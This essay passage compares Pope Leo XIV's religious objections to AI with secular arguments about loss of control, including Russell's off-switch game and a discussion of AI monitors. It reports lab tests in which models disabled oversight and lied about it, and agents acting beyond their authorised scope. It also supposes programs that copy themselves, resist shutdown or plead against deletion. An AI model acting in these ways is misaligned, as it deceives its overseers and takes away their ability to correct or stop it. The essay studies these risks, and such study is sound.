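Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who took part in the July assembly, said that he might reach a million people while the pope can reach two billion, according to Religion Watch. That reach doesn't by itself change what governments and companies do, and the Vatican's commission on AI has no authority over either. The commission could have more effect on Catholic institutions. Leo says in paragraphs 86 and 87 of his encyclical that the Church must apply social doctrine, including subsidiarity, to itself. Catholic organisations run thousands of hospitals, and if they refused to buy any triage system that their own staff couldn't test, correct and switch off, its makers would have a commercial reason to change it.

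## How the religious case compares with secular arguments about loss of control

Leo XIV and AI safety researchers would both support a hospital that refuses to buy a triage system it can't switch off. Leo XIV objects to making staff and patients live with a distant company's decisions, while the researchers worry that a sufficiently capable system might stop anyone, including the company, from switching it off. The researchers' argument makes no claim about God or human dignity, so believers and atheists can assess it on the same evidence.

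### The secular argument, step by step

Most versions of the argument share these steps:

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that has more resources and stays switched on.
3. Training does not guarantee that a system will pursue the goal its makers intended.
4. A capable system may therefore pursue a goal nobody wanted, and resist people who try to correct it.
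5. If it is capable enough, it may succeed, and people may never regain control.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out much of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular belief that a machine must always remain subject to the people who made it. His evidence was a draughts program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

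Wiener worried that machines would carry out instructions literally, as magic grants wishes in folk tales, not that they would hate people. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when a machine kills his son. Similarly, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

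He also saw that an off switch might not be enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but falls over because he gets no feedback from them about his position. Similarly, someone in charge of a very fast machine may have a working switch but not find out in time that she needs to use it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the second step in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system meant to cure a disease and a system meant to make paperclips would both have reason to acquire money and computing power, and to avoid being switched off, since neither could finish its task afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the last point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Bostrom also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a stupid or cruel one. Christians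 should find this easy to accept, because they have traditionally believed that the devil is both evil and much more intelligent than humans.

The second step shows only that staying switched on would be useful to a system, not that the system will try to stay on. A chess program would win more games if nobody unplugged it, but it evaluates only chess moves, so it does nothing to prevent being unplugged. A system needs information about its own situation before it can protect itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction came close to encouraging this behavior, the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

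The evidence for the third step is stronger. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in its training had distinguished that from collecting the coin. In another experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them that the answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

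People would lose control of a badly trained AI system only if three conditions held: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have put it somewhere it can do harm, such as a power grid. Experts disagree about whether all three will ever hold. Some think the result could be human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

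In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, though nobody permanently lost control of them.

### Russell's off switch

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues worked out a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or tell its owner and let her decide.

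Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Carrying it out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and she knows what she wants, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to her, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the value of acting without asking or of switching off, so the robot has a reason to let her control the switch.

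But the result depends on her judgement. If the robot is 90% sure that the plan is good, carrying it out without asking is worth 7, and asking is worth 9 if she never makes a mistake. If she always stops bad plans but also mistakenly stops a quarter of the good ones, asking is worth only 6.75, and the robot would serve her better by carrying out the plan without asking.

In this model, the owner makes the final decision because she knows something the robot doesn't. Basing human control on knowledge has the same weakness as basing human dignity on ability, since a machine that came to know people's interests better than they did would have less reason to defer to them. Leo instead wants people to be able to reject a system's plan because the decision is theirs, a reason that would still hold if the machine knew more than they did. But his argument doesn't give engineers a method for building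 a machine that accepts correction, which Russell is trying to provide.

### The two cases side by side

| | Religious case | Secular case about loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the harm? | People give up authority, responsibility or relationships that belong to them | People can't correct or stop a system, and it may leave them powerless or dead |
| Who causes it? | People who hand over decisions, revere what they have made or use AI to rule others | Developers who build systems whose goals they can't verify, usually without meaning any harm |
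| Does it depend on AI's abilities? | Mostly not, since a crude program can take a judge's place | Yes, since a weak system can't defeat attempts to stop it |
| What remedy follows? | Keep some decisions and offices with people, and spread power more widely | Research on alignment, testing, limits on what systems can reach, and slower development |
| What would count as success? | People govern themselves, answer for what they do and care for one another | AI does what people intend, and they can still correct it |

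The religious column combines arguments that individual leaders make separately, and it fits Jews, Christians and Muslims better than Buddhists.

Because the two sides differ over how much an AI's abilities matter, they become worried at different times. Pope Francis's complaint about judges who let a program decide a prisoner's future would have applied to a simple points system in 1990. A safety researcher could have ignored that system because anyone could unplug it. Safety researchers start to worry when systems can plan, deceive and copy themselves, and religious critics may have been objecting for decades by then.

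The religious and secular arguments are most similar on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "passive" loss of control. This happens when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome, even though no system has resisted them. For example, a bank might keep using its credit program for years after the last employee who could assess a loan without it has retired. Leo warns of something similar when he says that technology can become the standard for judging everything.

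Wiener's arguments belong to both the religious and the secular case. He returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about where cybernetics touches on religion, and called the machine a modern counterpart of the golem. He accused "gadget worshippers" of wanting a machine to make dangerous decisions so that they could avoid responsibility for them. The Vatican departments made almost the same complaint sixty years later.

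### An AI that governs well

Suppose a country puts an AI system in charge of its budget, courts and police. Twenty years later fewer children die, nobody is in prison for an opinion, and most people are content. Nobody can remove the system, though hardly anyone has wanted to.

A secular writer who judges by outcomes might think the country was reckless to let the system govern, because nobody could have known it would go well. She might also worry that the system would not stay kind after the first twenty years. But if she became certain that it would, she would have no remaining objection. The evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement of principles would still object, because they hold that God gave governing authority to human beings alone.

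Secular writers who value self-government would agree with the evangelicals that the arrangement is wrong. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1793 that a government that treats its subjects as children, however benevolently, is the worst despotism imaginable. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness lasts only as long as the master chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. The citizens have lost that capacity as a people, even if each still runs her own household.

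Some people who judge by outcomes might join them. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, argued in 1861 against even a perfectly good despot, on the grounds that people with no part in decisions become passive and stop developing their abilities. A study of clinicians provides a little evidence for this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. People who hadn't run a court for twenty years would presumably have lost much more of their ability to do so.

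The religious objection and the democratic one are still different. If a wise king whom nobody could depose replaced the AI, Kant and Pettit would object just as strongly. Many Christians in earlier centuries would not have, since their churches accepted hereditary kings and taught that a king would answer to God for his reign. In 1 Samuel 8, God warns the Israelites what a king will take from them, and then lets them have one. Those Christians would object to an AI ruler more because it can't answer to God than because nobody voted for it. Leo also cares about participation, so he would have both objections.

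A Buddhist who judged the system by its effect on suffering might agree with the writer who judges it by outcomes. Peter Hershock probably wouldn't, because contented people may have stopped examining what they want.

### An obedient AI with five owners

In the second case, a system far more capable than any person does exactly what a company's five directors tell it to do, and stops when they tell it to. The directors use it to win elections, ruin their competitors and set the terms on which everyone else works.

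The system stays under someone's control throughout, so this isn't loss of control as safety researchers define it. Their argument about loss of control stops applying at its third step, because training worked. Many of them would still be horrified, but they would need a different argument against it, such as the one about AI-enabled coups. Leo's objection to power in the hands of a few applies directly.

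Reducing one danger can also worsen the other. A government that feared that an AI would escape human control might license a single developer and forbid the rest, because one laboratory is easier to inspect than thirty. That could make an accident less likely but give five people more power than any government.

Someone who feared both dangers could split control of the off switch among the company, a regulator and a court. Any one of them could stop the system, and all three would have to agree before it started again. This would make an escape easier to halt and a takeover harder to carry out, but it would also let any one of the three stop a useful system out of spite or for a bribe.

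### An escape with no experience behind it

Another hypothetical case is a program that schedules deliveries for a shipping firm and has no conscious experiences. It copies itself onto other companies' computers because the copies help it meet its targets, and it ignores commands to stop.

Safety researchers make the simplest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception, planning and the other relevant abilities by what a system observably does, without assuming it is conscious.

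The religious arguments from stewardship and responsibility fit this case much better than the warnings about idolatry and the abuse of power, which don't apply because nobody worships the program or uses it to rule anyone. Under Exodus 21:28–29, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death is not liable if the ox has never gored before, but he is guilty of the death if people had warned him that it gored and he failed to keep it in. His guilt depends on what he knew, not on what the ox felt or wanted. After the incidents of 2026, developers would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them.

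### An escape by a machine that can suffer

Now suppose that the delivery program does have experiences. It is distressed by the prospect of deletion and asks people to leave it alone.

The same five steps apply if the program can suffer, but there is then a moral reason not to stop it. Wiener compared controlling intelligent machines to slavery, which he considered both cruel and self-contradictory. Owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful but also completely obedient, and he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. Wiener set the cruelty aside to concentrate on the contradiction, but the cruelty also matters if a program can suffer.

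A secular writer who counts all suffering and many Buddhists would weigh the program's distress against the harm it might do. *Magnifica Humanitas* offers no direct guidance, since Leo says such systems do not have experiences. A Catholic could still reason from the Church's teaching on animals, which forbids needless cruelty to them without giving them authority. All of them could agree to stop a dangerous program, and to store it instead of deleting it if that was equally safe.

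Their harder problem is that they might not be able to tell the last two programs apart, because a program without feelings could make the same plea if pleading helped it meet its targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. Someone who sincerely believed she was freeing a slave could therefore help a machine escape.

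### The charge of complacency

Secular critics say that religious leaders make people complacent by insisting that AI merely imitates intelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises what Leo writes about concentrated power and how little anyone understands these systems, but objects that his encyclical never discusses the risk that a misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity. He suspects that the omission comes from Leo's belief that AI understands nothing, which may lead someone to assume that AI will never be able to challenge people.

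Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes a similar complaint and points out that *Antiqua et nova* had discussed catastrophic risk sixteen months earlier. The omission is harder to excuse because the Vatican already knew about the subject.

The inference that Häggström fears is a bad one, because a chess program beats grandmasters whether or not it understands chess. But Leo doesn't make that inference, and in the same paragraph he says that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. The best reply on his behalf is that his denial should make people more worried. He says that these systems have no moral conscience. If he is right, neither conscience nor pity would stop a powerful system from doing something terrible. People who believed him would also be less likely to release a machine that begged to be let out.

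Assuming that AI is a tool encourages complacency more than believing that it feels nothing. According to an essay in The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion and public life, everyone recognizes the internet as a tool, whereas AI could substitute for human agency. Something can act in a person's place without feeling anything, and people who call AI a tool may not prepare for that.

Leo has spoken more directly since May. On 28 September 2026, a reporter on his flight home from France asked him about catastrophic risks from AI, which President Trump had called a hoax. Leo said that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", according to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He added that he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night.

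A month later, Pope Leo made an argument on X that a safety researcher could also have made. He wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control, as Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026).

These remarks show that Leo isn't complacent, but they carry much less authority than an encyclical, which Catholic schools and seminaries will teach for decades. The critics are right about what he left out of the encyclical, but wrong if they think he must accept that machines have minds before he can address it.

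Belief in providence could also make people complacent. A Christian who expects history to end with Christ's return may feel sure that God won't let a machine end it sooner. But popes haven't reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. John XXIII called for a ban on them in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis.

### The charge that safety is only technical

Religious critics reply that researchers could make AI perfectly safe without settling whose values it serves. Leo makes this argument about alignment, and the case of the five directors supports it.

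The best argument for working on control first is that people need to be able to control AI even if they disagree about what it should be used for. This is a good reason to fund safety research now, but the owners of AI systems may be deciding how to use them while everyone else is focused on control.

Russell's more ambitious answer is that the machine should learn what people prefer by observing what they do, rather than have its maker choose its values. But people prefer different things. If a city wants to flood a valley for a reservoir and the farmers there want to keep their homes, a machine that serves everyone has to decide how much each person's preference counts. Russell discusses this difficulty and leans towards adding the preferences up. That is itself a moral position, and Catholics reject it when the total favours killing an innocent person. Companies that profit from people's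 preferences may also have partly shaped them, as Hershock argues.

The charge is therefore fair against anyone who thinks alignment is sufficient, but many safety researchers don't think so, and also ask for laws, outside inspection and limits on what AI systems may do without permission. Religious leaders can't simply supply the missing values, because they disagree about contraception, divorce and who may be ordained.

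### Acting together for different reasons

The two sides have still worked together. Olah, an atheist, spoke at the encyclical's launch, where he described some of what goes on inside AI models as "mysterious, even unsettling" (Ahmed, *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI*). Clergy and computer scientists have also signed the same statements on superintelligence and on slower development.

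In September 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace the automated development of AI. In *Experts*, an article for the Catholic agency OSV News, Gina Christian (2026) asked two Catholic specialists about the warnings from the industry. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind a Catholic chatbot, called them "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, said that people close to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement.

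Green's reason is secular, and it is good but limited. Engineers know more than bishops about what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept or what those people should give up to reduce it.

Religious and secular critics share more of their reasons when they object to autonomous weapons. Silverman reported that in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They also mentioned harm to civilians and laws that lag behind the technology. Neither organisation speaks for a religion, but Francis could have made the same moral objection. Secular people can object to a machine choosing whom to kill even when it is under perfect control.

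People can cooperate for a long time without agreeing on their reasons. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that when some delegates were surprised that such different people had agreed on a list of human rights, the answer was that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. The Universal Declaration of 1948 has lasted despite that disagreement, though governments still argue about what particular rights require.

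An agreement on AI could run into the same trouble over the word "oversight". Leo wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research that uses AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Suppose an AI monitor catches 95 of every 100 dangerous actions and a team of people catches 60. A researcher whose only aim was to prevent loss of control would choose the monitor, while Leo would still want a person to decide. Having the monitor raise alerts and people rule on them would satisfy both until there were more alerts than people could read. If the law required only "effective oversight", a regulator could not tell from it whether to follow the researcher or Leo.
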